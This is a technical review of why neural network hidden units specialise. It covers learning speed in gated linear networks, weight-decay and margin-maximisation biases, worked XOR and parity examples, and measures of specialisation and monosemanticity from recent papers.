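The linear solution needs two units with input weights (0, 0, α) and (0, 0, −α) and output weights β and −β. Its outputs are +1 and −1 when αβΔ = 1. Under this condition, the sum of its squared weights, 2(α² + β²), is smallest when α = β, where it equals 4/Δ. The XOR solution needs four units, each with an input weight vector of length α pointing at one example, and it produces the same outputs when αβ√(2 + Δ²) = 1. Its smallest sum of squared weights is 8/√(2 + Δ²).

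At Δ = 0.5, the linear solution has a cost of 8 and the XOR solution has a cost of 5.33. At Δ = 1, their costs are 4 and 4.62. The costs are equal at Δ = √(2/3), where the learning speeds are also equal, because each solution's cost is 2/s. The solution that is learned faster therefore always has the lower cost on this task.

The position of the switch therefore does not distinguish between the two explanations. The weight calculation applies only to finished networks, while the learning-speed theory also predicts the loss at every step. Those predictions match the whole loss curves, which supports learning speed as the explanation for these runs. A better test would be a task on which the solution learned faster has the higher weight cost.

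### When a gated linear network matches a ReLU network

A gated linear network is equivalent to a ReLU network if the two give the same output on every training example throughout training. One can always construct an equivalent network by copying which examples each ReLU unit is active on. This copy helps explain the ReLU network only if the units share a few patterns of activity, because otherwise it is as complicated as the original.

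The formulas for learning speed require two more assumptions:

- **Shared axes.** The input directions that correlate with the targets must also be principal axes of the inputs, so that the network can learn each direction separately. If this fails, the theory still gives equations for training but not the simple curve above.
- **Aligned weights.** The hidden weights must line up with these directions early in training. Jarvis and colleagues regard this as equivalent to assuming that the network learns features successfully, which usually requires small starting weights.

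The analyses of networks with one hidden layer also assume that which inputs activate each unit is fixed from the start. In a real ReLU network, this changes while the units' weight vectors are changing direction, but with tiny starting weights the changes end before the loss begins to fall.

### Units that serve two contexts out of three

Jarvis and colleagues then applied the theory to a task in which the same objects appear in different contexts. The input encodes one of eight objects and one of three contexts, using a separate set of on/off inputs for each, which gives 24 examples. The network must output the object's properties. Some properties apply in every context, while each of the others should appear in only one, so it depends on a conjunction of object and context.

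The trained ReLU networks contained no units specific to one context, though separate units for each context would be a natural design. Their loss matched that of a gated linear network with four pathways. One pathway, the common pathway, was on for all 24 examples, and each of the other three was on in two contexts and off in the third.

The table shows how these pathways can produce a property that should have the value 1 in context 1 and 0 elsewhere.

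| Context | Common | On in 1 and 2 | On in 1 and 3 | On in 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | off | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | off | −2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | off | 1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |

The common pathway supplies the average over the contexts, and the other pathways supply the differences from that average. The pathway for contexts 2 and 3 contributes to a property that belongs to neither context, only to cancel what the other pathways produce for that property. Removing one pathway would therefore cause errors in contexts that seem unrelated to it.

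Jarvis and colleagues checked the result on the ReLU network itself. At regular intervals during training, they recorded which examples activated each unit, then grouped these activation patterns with a clustering algorithm. With four clusters, they recovered the same four patterns.

### Why sharing learns faster

With several outputs, s is the largest singular value of the table of average products between each input and each output, over the examples for which the pathway is on. This value measures the strength of the strongest single pattern in the table. Jarvis and colleagues argue in four steps that the shared pathways learn fastest.

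1. Removing an input or an output from a pathway can never increase s, so the fastest pathways use all of them.
2. The common pathway's inputs and outputs are never negative, so removing examples from it can only lower s. Units that are on for every example therefore learn first.
3. Once the common pathway has learned the average, the context inputs no longer correlate with the remaining error. A pathway for a single example would have to rely on one object input, which makes it slower.
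4. The remaining candidates are on in either one context or two. Jarvis and colleagues simulated both, and the pathways with two contexts learned faster. When they trained all six kinds together, the single-context pathways remained inactive.

The last step relies on simulation because s is the same for a pathway for contexts 1 and 2 as for one for context 3 alone. After the common pathway has fitted the average, the remaining errors for each object add up to zero over the three contexts, so the total error over contexts 1 and 2 is exactly minus the error in context 3. The two-context pathway's advantage may come from earlier in training, before the common pathway has finished. A pathway that is on in two contexts then has twice as many examples from which to learn the properties that apply everywhere, which would give it a head start.

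Jarvis and colleagues also claim that no other set of on/off patterns available to a ReLU layer would reproduce the loss curve. They base this on a lemma that a unit's activity can depend only on the context unless the unit is active on a single example. They show that, with two objects and two contexts, no unit can be active on exactly the pairs (object 2, context 1) and (object 1, context 2), for the same reason that one unit cannot compute XOR.

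The proof does not cover units that are off for one pair and on for the other three. For example, a unit with weights of −1 and 1 on the objects and 0.5 and 2 on the contexts has a weighted sum of −0.5 for the first object in the first context and a positive sum for the other three pairs. Because the proof does not rule out such units, the evidence for the four pathways comes mainly from the simulations and the clustering.

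### More contexts and a second hidden layer

Jarvis and colleagues repeated the experiment with four and five contexts. They again found one common pathway, along with as many other pathways as contexts. Each of these other pathways was on in all contexts except one, so with five contexts, a unit outside the common pathway served four.

Sharing did not reduce the number of pathways, since a design with a separate pathway for each context would need just as many. The networks also had more units than they needed, so a shortage did not cause the sharing. Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables. In these networks, units with mixed selectivity follow a regular pattern that is visible only across groups of units.

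A second hidden layer removes the limit on what units can respond to, because its units can combine object and context in ways that a single layer cannot. The networks made little use of this ability. All first-layer units were active on all examples, so that layer was effectively linear. The second layer again contained a common pathway and pathways that were active in two of the three contexts.

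However, the loss curves of 100 runs differed in timing, which had not happened with one hidden layer. The common pathway aligned after about 500 epochs, but the others took about 12,000. The weights did not always line up fully with the directions that the theory assumes, so some runs did not reach the best features. The gated linear network varied similarly between runs, and its typical loss curve was still close to the ReLU network's.

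## Why small weights favour a few units, each tied to few inputs

In the XOR task with an added third input, the solution that gradient descent learned faster also fitted the labels with smaller weights. Weight size can itself explain why units specialise. This explanation concerns where training ends rather than how it begins, and applies most directly when the loss includes a penalty on squared weights (weight decay). Very long training on a classification task has a similar effect even without the penalty.

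### From squared weights to a sum of sizes

Take one unit with output a ReLU(w · x). Multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing a by c leaves this output unchanged, but it changes the unit's sum of squared weights to

c²|w|² + a²/c²

This sum equals 2|a||w| + (c|w| − |a|/c)², so it is never below 2|a||w|. It reaches that minimum when c² = |a|/|w|, which gives the output weight and the input weight vector equal magnitude. For example, a unit with w = (3, 4) and a = 0.2 has a sum of squares of 25.04. Rescaling with c = 0.2 gives w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 1, which reduces the sum to its minimum of 2.

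Rescaling one unit does not affect the others. The smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling can reach for a whole network is therefore

2 × Σ_j |a_j| |w_j|

The size of unit j here means the product |a_j||w_j|. A penalty on squared weights amounts to a penalty on the units' total size. If the penalty covers hidden biases, each bias counts as one more entry of w_j. *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning* (Zeger and Pilanci, 2026) describes the balance between incoming and outgoing weights as a property of any unit whose activation function scales with its input, as ReLU does.

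A network can have a larger total size than it needs to compute its function, for example because it contains units that cancel each other out. The variation norm of a function is the smallest total size of any network, of any width, that computes it.

### Why this leaves most units at zero

A penalty on squared weights can switch units off, even though squaring usually makes the penalty on small values very small, because a unit's contribution is a product of two weights and the penalty covers both. Suppose a unit with input weights w is to contribute 0.01 to the output at an input where its activity is 1 when |w| = 1. If |w| is fixed at 1 and only the output weight is penalised, the penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001. If both layers are penalised, the smallest possible penalty is 0.02, reached when |w| and the output weight are both 0.1. As the contribution shrinks, the ratio of penalty to contribution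 goes to zero in the first case but stays at 2 in the second.

For example, two units must together raise the output by 1. Unit A raises it by 1 times its size, and unit B by 0.8 times its size. If the penalty is the sum of the sizes, A alone gives a penalty of 1, B alone gives 1.25, and every mixture falls in between, so the best choice leaves B at zero. If the penalty is the sum of squared sizes, the best choice is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, which gives a penalty of 0.61, compared with 1 for A alone. A sum of squares therefore favours using every unit that helps at all.

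Zeger and Pilanci present a theorem that makes this general for networks with one hidden layer. With squared error, weight decay and enough hidden units, training has the same optimum as a convex problem, which has no inferior local minima. The convex problem has one group of variables for each pairing of a set of training examples that a unit can be active on with a sign of the output weight. Its penalty is the sum of the groups' Euclidean lengths. Statisticians call this penalty the group Lasso and use it because it sets whole groups exactly to zero. Zeger and Pilanci also recall a result by Bengio and colleagues that, with a penalty on the size of the output weights, some optimal network needs at most n + 1 units for n training examples.

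The sum of sizes limits directions, however, and not strictly the number of units, since duplicated units can survive.

### The cheapest XOR network

For XOR with inputs of +1 or −1 and no biases, the calculation takes only a few lines. Consider a unit of size 1 with a positive output weight, whose weight vector makes an angle t, between 0 and 45 degrees, with the direction of (1, −1). Its output at (1, −1), where the label is +1, is √2 cos t. It is also active on one of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the label is −1, and its output there is √2 sin t. Its total of label times output over the four examples, which I will call its yield, is therefore

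yield = √2 (cos t − sin t)

The table gives this yield and the total size a network needs to produce outputs of exactly +1 and −1 if its units lie at angle t on both sides of each of the four corner directions.

| Angle from the corner direction | Yield per unit of size | Total size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 10° | 1.15 | 3.49 |
| 22.5° | 0.77 | 5.23 |
| 40° | 0.17 | 22.9 |
| 45° | 0 | no solution |

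The first row is the four-unit network with one unit per corner. Each unit has size 1/√2, so the total size is 2√2, or about 2.83. This is the smallest total possible if label times output must be at least 1 on every example. Label times output then sums to at least 4 over the four examples. A unit of size 1 adds at most √2 to that sum, so the total size must be at least 4/√2 = 2√2.

The argument also shows what every cheapest network looks like. A single unit away from a corner would lower the yield, and any output larger than 1 would use size for nothing. All units must therefore point at corners, with the matching output sign, and the units at each corner must have sizes that add up to 1/√2. The function is then always

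f(x) = ½ (|x_1 − x_2| − |x_1 + x_2|)

Hidden biases do not reduce the weight penalty. At a corner direction, a bias of b on a weight vector of length 1 lowers the yield from √2 to √2 − |b|, until the yield reaches zero, and a bias does not raise the yield in any other direction. An output bias does not reduce the penalty either, because the labels add up to zero, but it allows other networks to reach the same minimum. The two-unit solutions that Theiss and colleagues numbered types 2 and 5 have the same total penalty of 2√2, so the penalty alone does not determine whether a network uses two specialised units or four.

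With explicit weight decay, we can also see why units away from the corners end at exactly zero. Let the loss be half the summed squared error plus β times the sum of squared weights. The loss is lowest when the outputs have size 1 − √2β instead of 1. With β = 0.1, they are 0.86, which leaves an error of 0.14 on each example. Enlarging a corner unit by a small amount δ then lowers the error term by 0.14 × 1.41 × δ = 0.2δ and raises the penalty by the same amount, 2βδ = 0.2δ. Adding a unit at 22.5 degrees also raises the penalty by 0.2δ but lowers the error term by only 0.11δ, so the unit shrinks back to zero. Once β exceeds about 0.71, even a corner unit adds more penalty than it removes error, and all weights go to zero.

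In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of proof for several other tasks. They choose a weighting of the training examples, find the units with the highest yield under it, and combine these units into a network that has the same margin on every example. Finding such a weighting and network proves that the network is optimal and that every optimal network contains only units with the highest yield under that weighting. For XOR, weighting the four examples equally is enough. Gradient descent from small weights also starts with all examples weighted equally, so the directions in which units grow fastest at first are the ones that need the least weight norm for a given margin at the end of training.

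### Long training without a penalty

Under the logistic loss (binary cross-entropy), a network that classifies every example correctly can always lower its loss by enlarging its weights, so the weights keep growing and only their relative sizes can settle. At that stage, the loss on an example is close to exp(−y f(x)), where y f(x) is the example's margin. An example with a margin of 10 therefore contributes about 22,000 times as much to the loss as one with a margin of 20. Training then mostly raises the smallest margin relative to the size of the weights.

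*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the mathematical results on this. They concern gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all weights are multiplied by c. ReLU networks without an output bias qualify. If the loss becomes small enough at some point, the proportions of the weights converge to a KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights with a margin of at least 1. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, just as a point of zero slope does for a function without constraints. It need not be the best solution, or even better than its neighbours. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro) examines, for several architectures, whether the KKT point is a local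 or global optimum.

The first-order conditions already say a good deal about individual units. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) writes them out for a ReLU network with one hidden layer:

w_j = a_j × Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i, summed over the examples on which unit j is active

Each λ_i is nonnegative, and it is positive only if example i has a margin of exactly 1. Examples on a unit's boundary may contribute to its weight vector with any fraction of their λ_i. Every weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, where an input's label and the unit's output weight determine the sign of its coefficient.

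At every KKT point of XOR without biases, this equation forces all nonzero units to point at corners. If a unit with a positive output weight is active on (1, 1), where the label is −1, that input contributes a term to w that points away from (1, 1). Nothing offsets this term, because the unit cannot also be active on (−1, −1) and the other two inputs are perpendicular to (1, 1). So w · (1, 1) is zero or negative, which contradicts the assumption that the unit is active there. The same reasoning excludes activity on (−1, −1), so w must be perpendicular to both inputs and point at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Negative units follow the same rule with the labels exchanged. Every KKT point also has the smallest possible total size, 2√2. If gradient flow brings the loss low enough, it approaches the specialised solution from any starting weights.

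This does not contradict the experiment by Theiss and colleagues, in which 42% of the successful runs ended in one of the four types that need larger weights, because their networks had output biases, which the theorem does not cover, and they trained with Adam.

Convergence can also take far longer than any realistic training run. For a linear classifier, Vardi reports that the distance from the largest-margin direction after T steps is generally of order 1/log T, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. When training stops, the scale of the initial weights can still determine which solution the network resembles.

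A weaker form of the balance between layers holds in deeper networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) proves that at certain KKT points of a related problem, the length of a hidden unit's incoming weight vector is proportional to that of its outgoing weight vector, so if one is zero, the other is too.

### Training both layers or only the output weights

A KKT point may be a poor solution in a narrow network. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, showed that very wide networks can avoid this. In the limit of infinitely many units, the network becomes a distribution of units over all directions, and training both layers on the logistic loss leads to the function with the largest possible margin for its variation norm. This is a global optimum, although the training problem is not convex.

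The theorem requires starting weights that cover all directions, since units that all start with the same weights stay identical. The proof also assumes that the proportions of the weights converge, and Chizat and Bach leave open whether they do. The activation function must be smooth, so the theorem covers squared ReLU units but not ordinary ones. For ordinary ReLU units, they have a partial result under an assumption that they call arguably too strong. The theorem gives no bound on the width or training time needed.

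If the input weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights train, gradient descent instead converges to the classifier with the largest margin for a given sum of squared output weights. In a wide network, this is a kernel method, which classifies a new input by comparing it with the training inputs through a fixed similarity function. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021) contrasts this sum of squares over all possible units with the sum of absolute values that applies when both layers train. The sum of squares yields functions that combine infinitely many units, while the sum of absolute values often yields functions that need only a few.

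On XOR, when input weights are spread evenly over all directions, each unit's final output weight is proportional to its yield. A unit at 22.5 degrees from a corner gets 54% of the output weight of a unit at the corner, and one at 40 degrees gets 12%. Only units exactly halfway between two corners get none. The network classifies XOR correctly, but no group of units stands apart from the rest.

Chizat and Bach tested both kinds of training on ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. In the first two input coordinates, each data point lay in one of nine disks on a three-by-three grid, and each disk had a random label. Any other coordinates were random numbers unrelated to the label.

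With only the two relevant inputs, training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight segments, while training only the output weights gave smooth curves. With more inputs, training both layers also gave a lower average test error over 20 runs. This held with 15 inputs and varying numbers of examples, and with 256 examples and varying numbers of inputs. The 2021 review reproduces this comparison and adds an experiment in which ReLU networks learned to imitate a fixed network of four units. With 100 or 1,000 hidden units, all the learned units converged to those four, whereas a network with only five could fail to find them.

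Another run started from very large weights, with a standard deviation of 40, and used a correspondingly small step size. The classifier first approached the solution of a kernel method, since the units had barely moved. After many more steps, it went on to the solution with the largest margin under the variation norm. Fixed-feature behaviour was therefore a stage of training in this run, and stopping early would have left the network in that stage.

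A bound on the test error helps to explain the advantage of training both layers. The bound grows with the ratio of the inputs' length to the distance between the two classes, raised to a power of about (r + 3)/2. For the variation norm, r can be the number of directions that matter, which is two in these experiments, so the power is about 2.5. For the kernel method, Chizat and Bach prove the bound only with r equal to the number of inputs, which is 15, so the power is about 9. If the unspecified constant is 1, even the smaller bound is far above 1 for 256 examples, so the bounds help to explain why the methods might differ but not by how much.

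### Units that match the terms of a formula

*On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs* (Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2022) studies tasks that can have more conjunctions. A DNF is read-once if no variable appears in more than one term, as in "(x_1 and x_2) or (x_3 and x_4 and x_5)". XOR is not one of these tasks, since both of its terms use both inputs. The inputs were uniformly distributed, and the network was convex, which for ReLU units with fixed output weights means these weights are not negative.

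In their experiments, gradient methods found compact networks whose units aligned with the terms, even though many other networks also had no training errors. They proved that networks that fit the training set by memorising individual examples are not KKT points, so gradient flow cannot converge to them. They also proved that the globally optimal KKT points are exactly the networks aligned with the terms. The proofs do not exclude other KKT points that neither memorise nor reach the optimum, and the evidence that training avoids those comes from the experiments.

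The weight costs of the two kinds of network are far apart. Suppose there are ten inputs of +1 or −1 and the target is a single term, "x_1 and x_2". The network

ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − 1

outputs +1 when the term holds and −1 otherwise, with a sum of squared input weights of 2. A memorising network needs a unit for each of the 256 inputs that satisfy the term. For such an input p, the unit is ReLU(p · x − 8), which returns 2 at p and 0 everywhere else. This network gives the same answers on all 1,024 inputs, but its squared input weights add up to 2,560, even without counting the biases.

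The equation for KKT points helps explain why memorising units are unstable. If a unit is active on a single training example p and clearly inactive on all others, its weight vector must be a positive multiple of p. Its bias, which obeys the same equation with every input set to 1, must also be positive. Such a unit is active on any input that agrees with p in at least five of the ten places, as 62% of all inputs do. Unless the training set is tiny, it contains some of these inputs besides p, which contradicts the assumption that the unit is active only on p.

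A unit aligned with the term is active only on examples where x_1 = x_2 = 1. Each of the other inputs is +1 in half of these examples and −1 in the other half, so these inputs cancel when the examples are added, leaving a weight vector along (1, 1, 0, ..., 0).

When the output weights are fixed, training can no longer move weight from one layer to the other, so the penalty on a unit is its squared length instead of its size. Splitting a unit into two copies of half the length keeps the output the same and halves the penalty. The minimum therefore limits the units' directions but does not discourage copies.

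### Sparse parity

Morwani and colleagues worked out which hidden units maximise the margin for parity on k relevant bits out of n. Their networks have no biases and one output for each of the two labels. Each hidden unit raises its weighted sum to the power k instead of applying a ReLU.

Their theorem requires at least 2^(k−1) hidden units. Every network with the largest margin then satisfies the following conditions:

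- Each unit with nonzero weights reads all k relevant bits and none of the others.
- Its weights on the relevant bits all have the same magnitude, which equals the length of its output weight vector.
- The product of the signs of its input weights matches the label that its output weights support.

The margin is relative to an unusual norm, which takes the length of each unit's input and output weights together, raises it to the power k + 1 and sums the results over units. Multiplying all of a unit's weights by c multiplies its contribution by c^(k+1), so each unit adds to this norm in proportion to its contribution, as happens with squared weights for ReLU units. With ordinary squared weights and a squared activation, a contribution eight times as large would add only four times as much to the sum, which would favour concentrating the output in a few large units.

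In an experiment with four relevant bits out of ten and a small penalty based on the matching norm, gradient descent approached the predicted margin, and the largest units had the predicted form. The theory guarantees these results only for the global minimum of the penalised loss as the penalty goes to zero, not for the solution gradient descent finds.

For k = 2, the activation is a square and two units are enough. With the label −x_1 x_2, the network with one output is

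f(x) = ¼ (x_1 − x_2)² − ¼ (x_1 + x_2)²

One unit returns 4 at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the other returns 4 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so neither detects a conjunction. The first unit solves XOR by itself, because squaring discards the sign that separates opposite corners. A bias-free ReLU network needs two units, one for each sign, to produce the same pattern. Whether small weights lead to one unit per input combination therefore depends on the activation function as well as the task.

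With three bits, the units are even further from conjunction detectors. Four units suffice:

24 x_1 x_2 x_3 = (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)³ − (x_1 + x_2 − x_3)³ − (x_1 − x_2 + x_3)³ + (x_1 − x_2 − x_3)³

At (1, 1, 1), the four terms contribute 27, −1, −1 and −1. Each unit responds most strongly to one pattern and its opposite, but its output is never zero, and the right answer requires all four units.

### Few units and few inputs per unit

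A network may be called sparse because it uses few units or because each unit depends on few inputs. Keeping weights small directly encourages the use of few units, because the total size adds up over units, but it does not directly encourage each unit to depend on few inputs. Rotating a weight vector does not change its length, so (1, 0) is as long as (0.71, 0.71), although the first uses one input and the second uses two.

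For example, rotating the XOR inputs by 45 degrees moves the examples to (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0), labelled +1, and to (0, √2) and (0, −√2), labelled −1. The network with the smallest total size again has four units and a total size of 2√2, and its units still point at the examples. Each unit now has one nonzero input weight instead of two, although only the coordinates have changed. A penalty on the sum of absolute input weights would differ between the two versions, since that sum is 2 for (1, −1) and only 1.41 for the equally long (√2, 0).

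Morwani and colleagues found the same thing in modular addition, a larger task in which the network receives two one-hot encoded numbers and must output their sum modulo a prime p. With squared activations and the corresponding norm, each unit in a largest-margin network has weights that follow a cosine wave of a single frequency, and together the units use all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Each unit has weights on nearly every input, so it is simple only in the Fourier description that suits the task. ReLU networks trained with ordinary weight decay came close to one frequency per unit, with about 90% of a typical unit's power in its strongest frequency.

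Units put weight on few inputs when the label depends on few inputs and the others don't help fit the training data. Suppose the label is the XOR of two of d inputs, each +1 or −1, and the training set contains all 2^d combinations. For any fixed setting of the irrelevant inputs, their contribution to a unit's weighted sum acts like a bias on the two relevant ones, and a bias never raises the yield. Weight on an irrelevant input therefore makes w longer without raising the yield. The network with the smallest total size gives these inputs zero weight, and that size is 2√2 whether d is 2 or 10,000.

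Lee (2026), in *Explicit integral representations and quantitative bounds for two-layer ReLU networks*, finds something similar for approximating polynomials with wide networks. The error bounds depend on the polynomial's coefficients and the distribution of the data, with no explicit dependence on the number of inputs. For the product x_1 x_2, the measure of the polynomial's size in these bounds is 1 however many other inputs there are. Lee compares his representations with trained networks in only some examples, and notes that a careful study would be needed to establish whether they describe what training finds.

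When the training set is limited, irrelevant inputs also affect the weights. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, each example had 40,000 inputs and was mostly random. The weight vector at a KKT point is a weighted sum of training examples, so it includes their random parts, and almost none of its 40,000 entries would be zero. A unit may therefore specialise in one cluster and still have nonzero weights on nearly every input.

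## Measuring specialisation in trained weights

Counting zero weights does not measure specialisation, because specialised units may have few of them. Abedsoltan and colleagues use two scores, one for the direction of a unit's weight vector and one for the unit's activity. Their data form K clusters. Cluster c has a mean μ_c and a predictive direction v_c, which are perpendicular vectors of length 1. For an input x from cluster c, the target is a function of v_c · x plus a little noise. The directions differ between clusters, and the functions may too, so the network must identify an input's cluster and apply that cluster's rule.

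### One score for direction, one for activity

The specialisation score of a unit with weight vector w, for cluster c, is

S_c = √((w · μ_c)² + (w · v_c)²) / |w|

S_c is the cosine of the angle between w and the plane that contains μ_c and v_c. The unit's score S is the largest S_c, and the unit counts as belonging to the cluster with that score. Abedsoltan and colleagues call a unit specialised if S is at least 0.9, which means that at least 81% of w's squared length lies in that cluster's plane.

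A unit's activation energy on a cluster is the average of its squared activity over the inputs from that cluster. The monosemanticity score M is the unit's energy on its own cluster divided by the sum of its energies on all K clusters. M is 1/K for a unit that responds equally to every cluster and 1 for a unit that responds only to its own.

Suppose each of 25 clusters has one input for its mean and another for its predictive direction. A ReLU unit has weight 2 on cluster 1's mean input, 1 on cluster 1's predictive input and 0.5 on an irrelevant input. The unit's specialisation score is √5/√5.25, or about 0.98.

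To calculate M, let the mean input of cluster 1 be exactly 1 for inputs from that cluster and 0 for all others, and let the other two inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The unit's weighted sum is then normal with standard deviation s = √1.25. Its mean m is 2 + b on cluster 1 and b on every other cluster, where b is the bias. The activation energy on a cluster is

(m² + s²) Φ(m/s) + m s φ(m/s)

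where Φ is the standard normal probability used earlier and φ is the height of the bell curve.

| Bias | Energy on cluster 1 | Energy on each other cluster | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.24 | 0.625 | 0.26 |
| −1 | 2.13 | 0.119 | 0.43 |
| −2 | 0.625 | 0.013 | 0.66 |

All three versions have the same specialisation score, because S leaves out the bias. With no bias, the unit responds eight times as strongly to its own cluster as to any other, but the other 24 clusters together still supply three quarters of its energy.

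Changing the weight of 2 to −2 leaves S at 0.98 but, with no bias, lowers M to 0.001. This is because the unit now barely activates on its own cluster and activates on half the inputs from every other cluster. A specialised unit therefore need not be monosemantic, and calculating M requires data as well as weights.

### Four activation functions on the same data

Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks of 4,096 units on data with 25 clusters and 60 inputs. Of these inputs, 25 carried the cluster means, 25 carried the predictive directions and ten were irrelevant. The curves were quadratic, cubic, sine or hyperbolic tangent. They trained the networks from small starting weights on 500,000 examples.

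Besides ReLU, they tried GELU, a smooth version of it, and two gated activation functions. A gated unit has two weight vectors and multiplies the results. In ReGLU its activity is

ReLU(w_g · x + b_g) × (w_v · x + b_v)

and SwiGLU replaces the ReLU with the smooth function t/(1 + e^(−t)). A gated unit counts as specialised only if both of its weight vectors lie close to the plane of the same cluster.

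They scored only the active units, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the units' total size. For ReLU and GELU, size is again |a| |w|, so the set can include duplicated and cancelling units. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Activation function | Active units | Specialised, of active | M above ½, of specialised | Mean M of specialised | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 0.65 | 0.054 |
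| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 0.44 | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 0.95 | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 0.67 | 0.005 |

ReLU has the smallest share of specialised units but the largest number, because nearly all its units are active. It has about 610, compared with 335 for GELU, 180 for ReGLU and 144 for SwiGLU. About 400 of its specialised units have an M above ½, which is 10% of its active units. ReGLU's specialised units are the most selective, but SwiGLU has the lowest test error, so the scores do not rank the networks by accuracy.

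To find out how much specialisation could arise by chance, Abedsoltan and colleagues gave the active units random directions. They kept the lengths of each weight vector's mean and predictive parts and did not change the weights on irrelevant inputs. In 5,000 repetitions for each trained network, no randomly directed unit reached a score of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.7, 32% of the trained ReLU units counted as specialised, compared with 0.02% of the randomly directed ones. For M, the baseline is 0.04, the score of a unit that responds equally to all 25 clusters.

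A second experiment had 50 clusters and only 40 inputs, so the means and directions could not all be perpendicular. Under ReLU, 22% of the active units were specialised, and 99.5% of these had an M above ½. Under GELU, 75% of the active units were specialised, and 65% of these had an M above ½. When each cluster's target depended on three directions instead of one, the ReLU results hardly changed, and 95% of the active ReGLU units were specialised.

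The selectivity of specialised ReLU units was 66% on one data set and over 99% on another of the same general kind. The experiments also differed in noise, geometry and weight decay, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The results show that a percentage measured on one synthetic task does not generalise to all ReLU networks.

### What the theorem guarantees

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved, in a simpler setting, that units specialise early in training. The clusters' means and predictive directions are all perpendicular to one another, the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and every cluster has the same cubic curve, (t³ − 3t)/√6. The network uses ReLU units without biases. Its hidden weights start in random directions with length ε, and its output weights start at zero. Training takes infinitely small steps on the whole distribution.

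While the output is near zero, each unit turns independently in the direction that increases the size of the average of label times activity. For a weight vector of length 1, let p_c be its component along v_c and q_c its component along μ_c. The average is then proportional to

−Σ_c p_c³ q_c exp(−q_c²/2)

A cluster contributes to the sum only if the unit has weight on both the cluster's mean and its predictive direction. Each term scales with about the fourth power of the weights, so splitting the weight evenly between two clusters roughly halves the sum's maximum, and units therefore settle on one cluster.

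The theorem states that, for almost every random start, each unit comes as close as desired to the plane of a single cluster if ε is small enough. The time this takes does not depend on ε. Each unit is equally likely to end up near any cluster's plane, independently of the others, so 196 units are enough to cover all 25 clusters with 99% probability.

These units are specialised but hardly monosemantic. A single cluster's term is largest when a unit has a component of 0.89 along the predictive direction and 0.46 along the mean, up to sign. By symmetry, half of the units have a negative component along their cluster's mean. With 25 clusters, M is about 0.08 for a unit with a positive component and about 0.02 for one with a negative component, both close to the uniform baseline of 0.04. Units in the experiments could be more monosemantic for two reasons. The means varied much less within a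 cluster, and each unit had a bias.

In the theorem every unit specialises, whereas 84% of the active ReLU units in the first experiment scored below 0.9. These results are compatible because the theorem covers only the early part of training, while the output is still negligible. Units may lose their alignment later, and the experiment's starting weights may not have been small enough for all of them to align.

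### Data needs compared with a single global representation

Specialised units can reduce how much data a network needs. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared their networks with the Recursive Feature Machine, a kernel method that learns which input directions matter. It averages the target's slopes over all inputs into one matrix, then stretches the input space along the directions in which the target changes most. This works well if the target depends on the same direction everywhere. With 50 clusters, the matrix shows that many directions matter but not which direction belongs to which cluster.

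In tests with 20,000 to 500,000 training examples, the Recursive Feature Machine did about as well as the networks when there were only one or two clusters, and much better than an ordinary kernel method, which does not learn directions. As the number of clusters grew, its lead over the ordinary method shrank, and the networks did better than both. With enough data, the networks also did better than ordinary kernel methods fitted separately to each true cluster, and came close to Recursive Feature Machines fitted the same way, although the networks never received the cluster labels.

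A second theorem shows that this gap can grow without limit. It applies to bounded curves and clusters that the mean inputs identify exactly. Suppose training picks the ReLU network with the lowest training error among those whose sum of squared weights stays below a limit. Given on the order of K⁷ examples, where K is the number of clusters, the network's error tends to zero as K grows. The Recursive Feature Machine keeps a nonzero error if the number of examples grows only as a power of K, even if it is given the exact matrix of slopes.

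For 25 clusters, K⁷ is about six billion, far more than the 500,000 examples in the experiments, so the theorem does not predict how much data a real network needs. The theorem also describes the best network within the weight limit, which gradient descent may not find.

The trained networks' activity also reveals the clusters. Abedsoltan and colleagues froze a ReLU network and described each input by each active unit's share of the total contribution, ignoring signs. They then grouped the inputs by these descriptions, using a clustering algorithm given only the number of clusters. Using a separate Recursive Feature Machine for each group worked better than using a single global one, and nearly as well as using one for each true cluster. This test uses the whole layer, so it can succeed even if few units are monosemantic.

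### How many units carry a class

Scores for individual units do not show how many other units do the same job. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) defines a unit's code as the set of classes that activate it. The paper calls a layer's coding sparse if only a few units have codes, redundant if a large group of units shares each code, and analog if all units respond to all classes with different strengths.

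Researchers cannot distinguish the first two cases with similarity matrices, which compare hidden activity for pairs of inputs. The matrix is the same, up to an overall scale, whether each class activates one unit or half of the layer.

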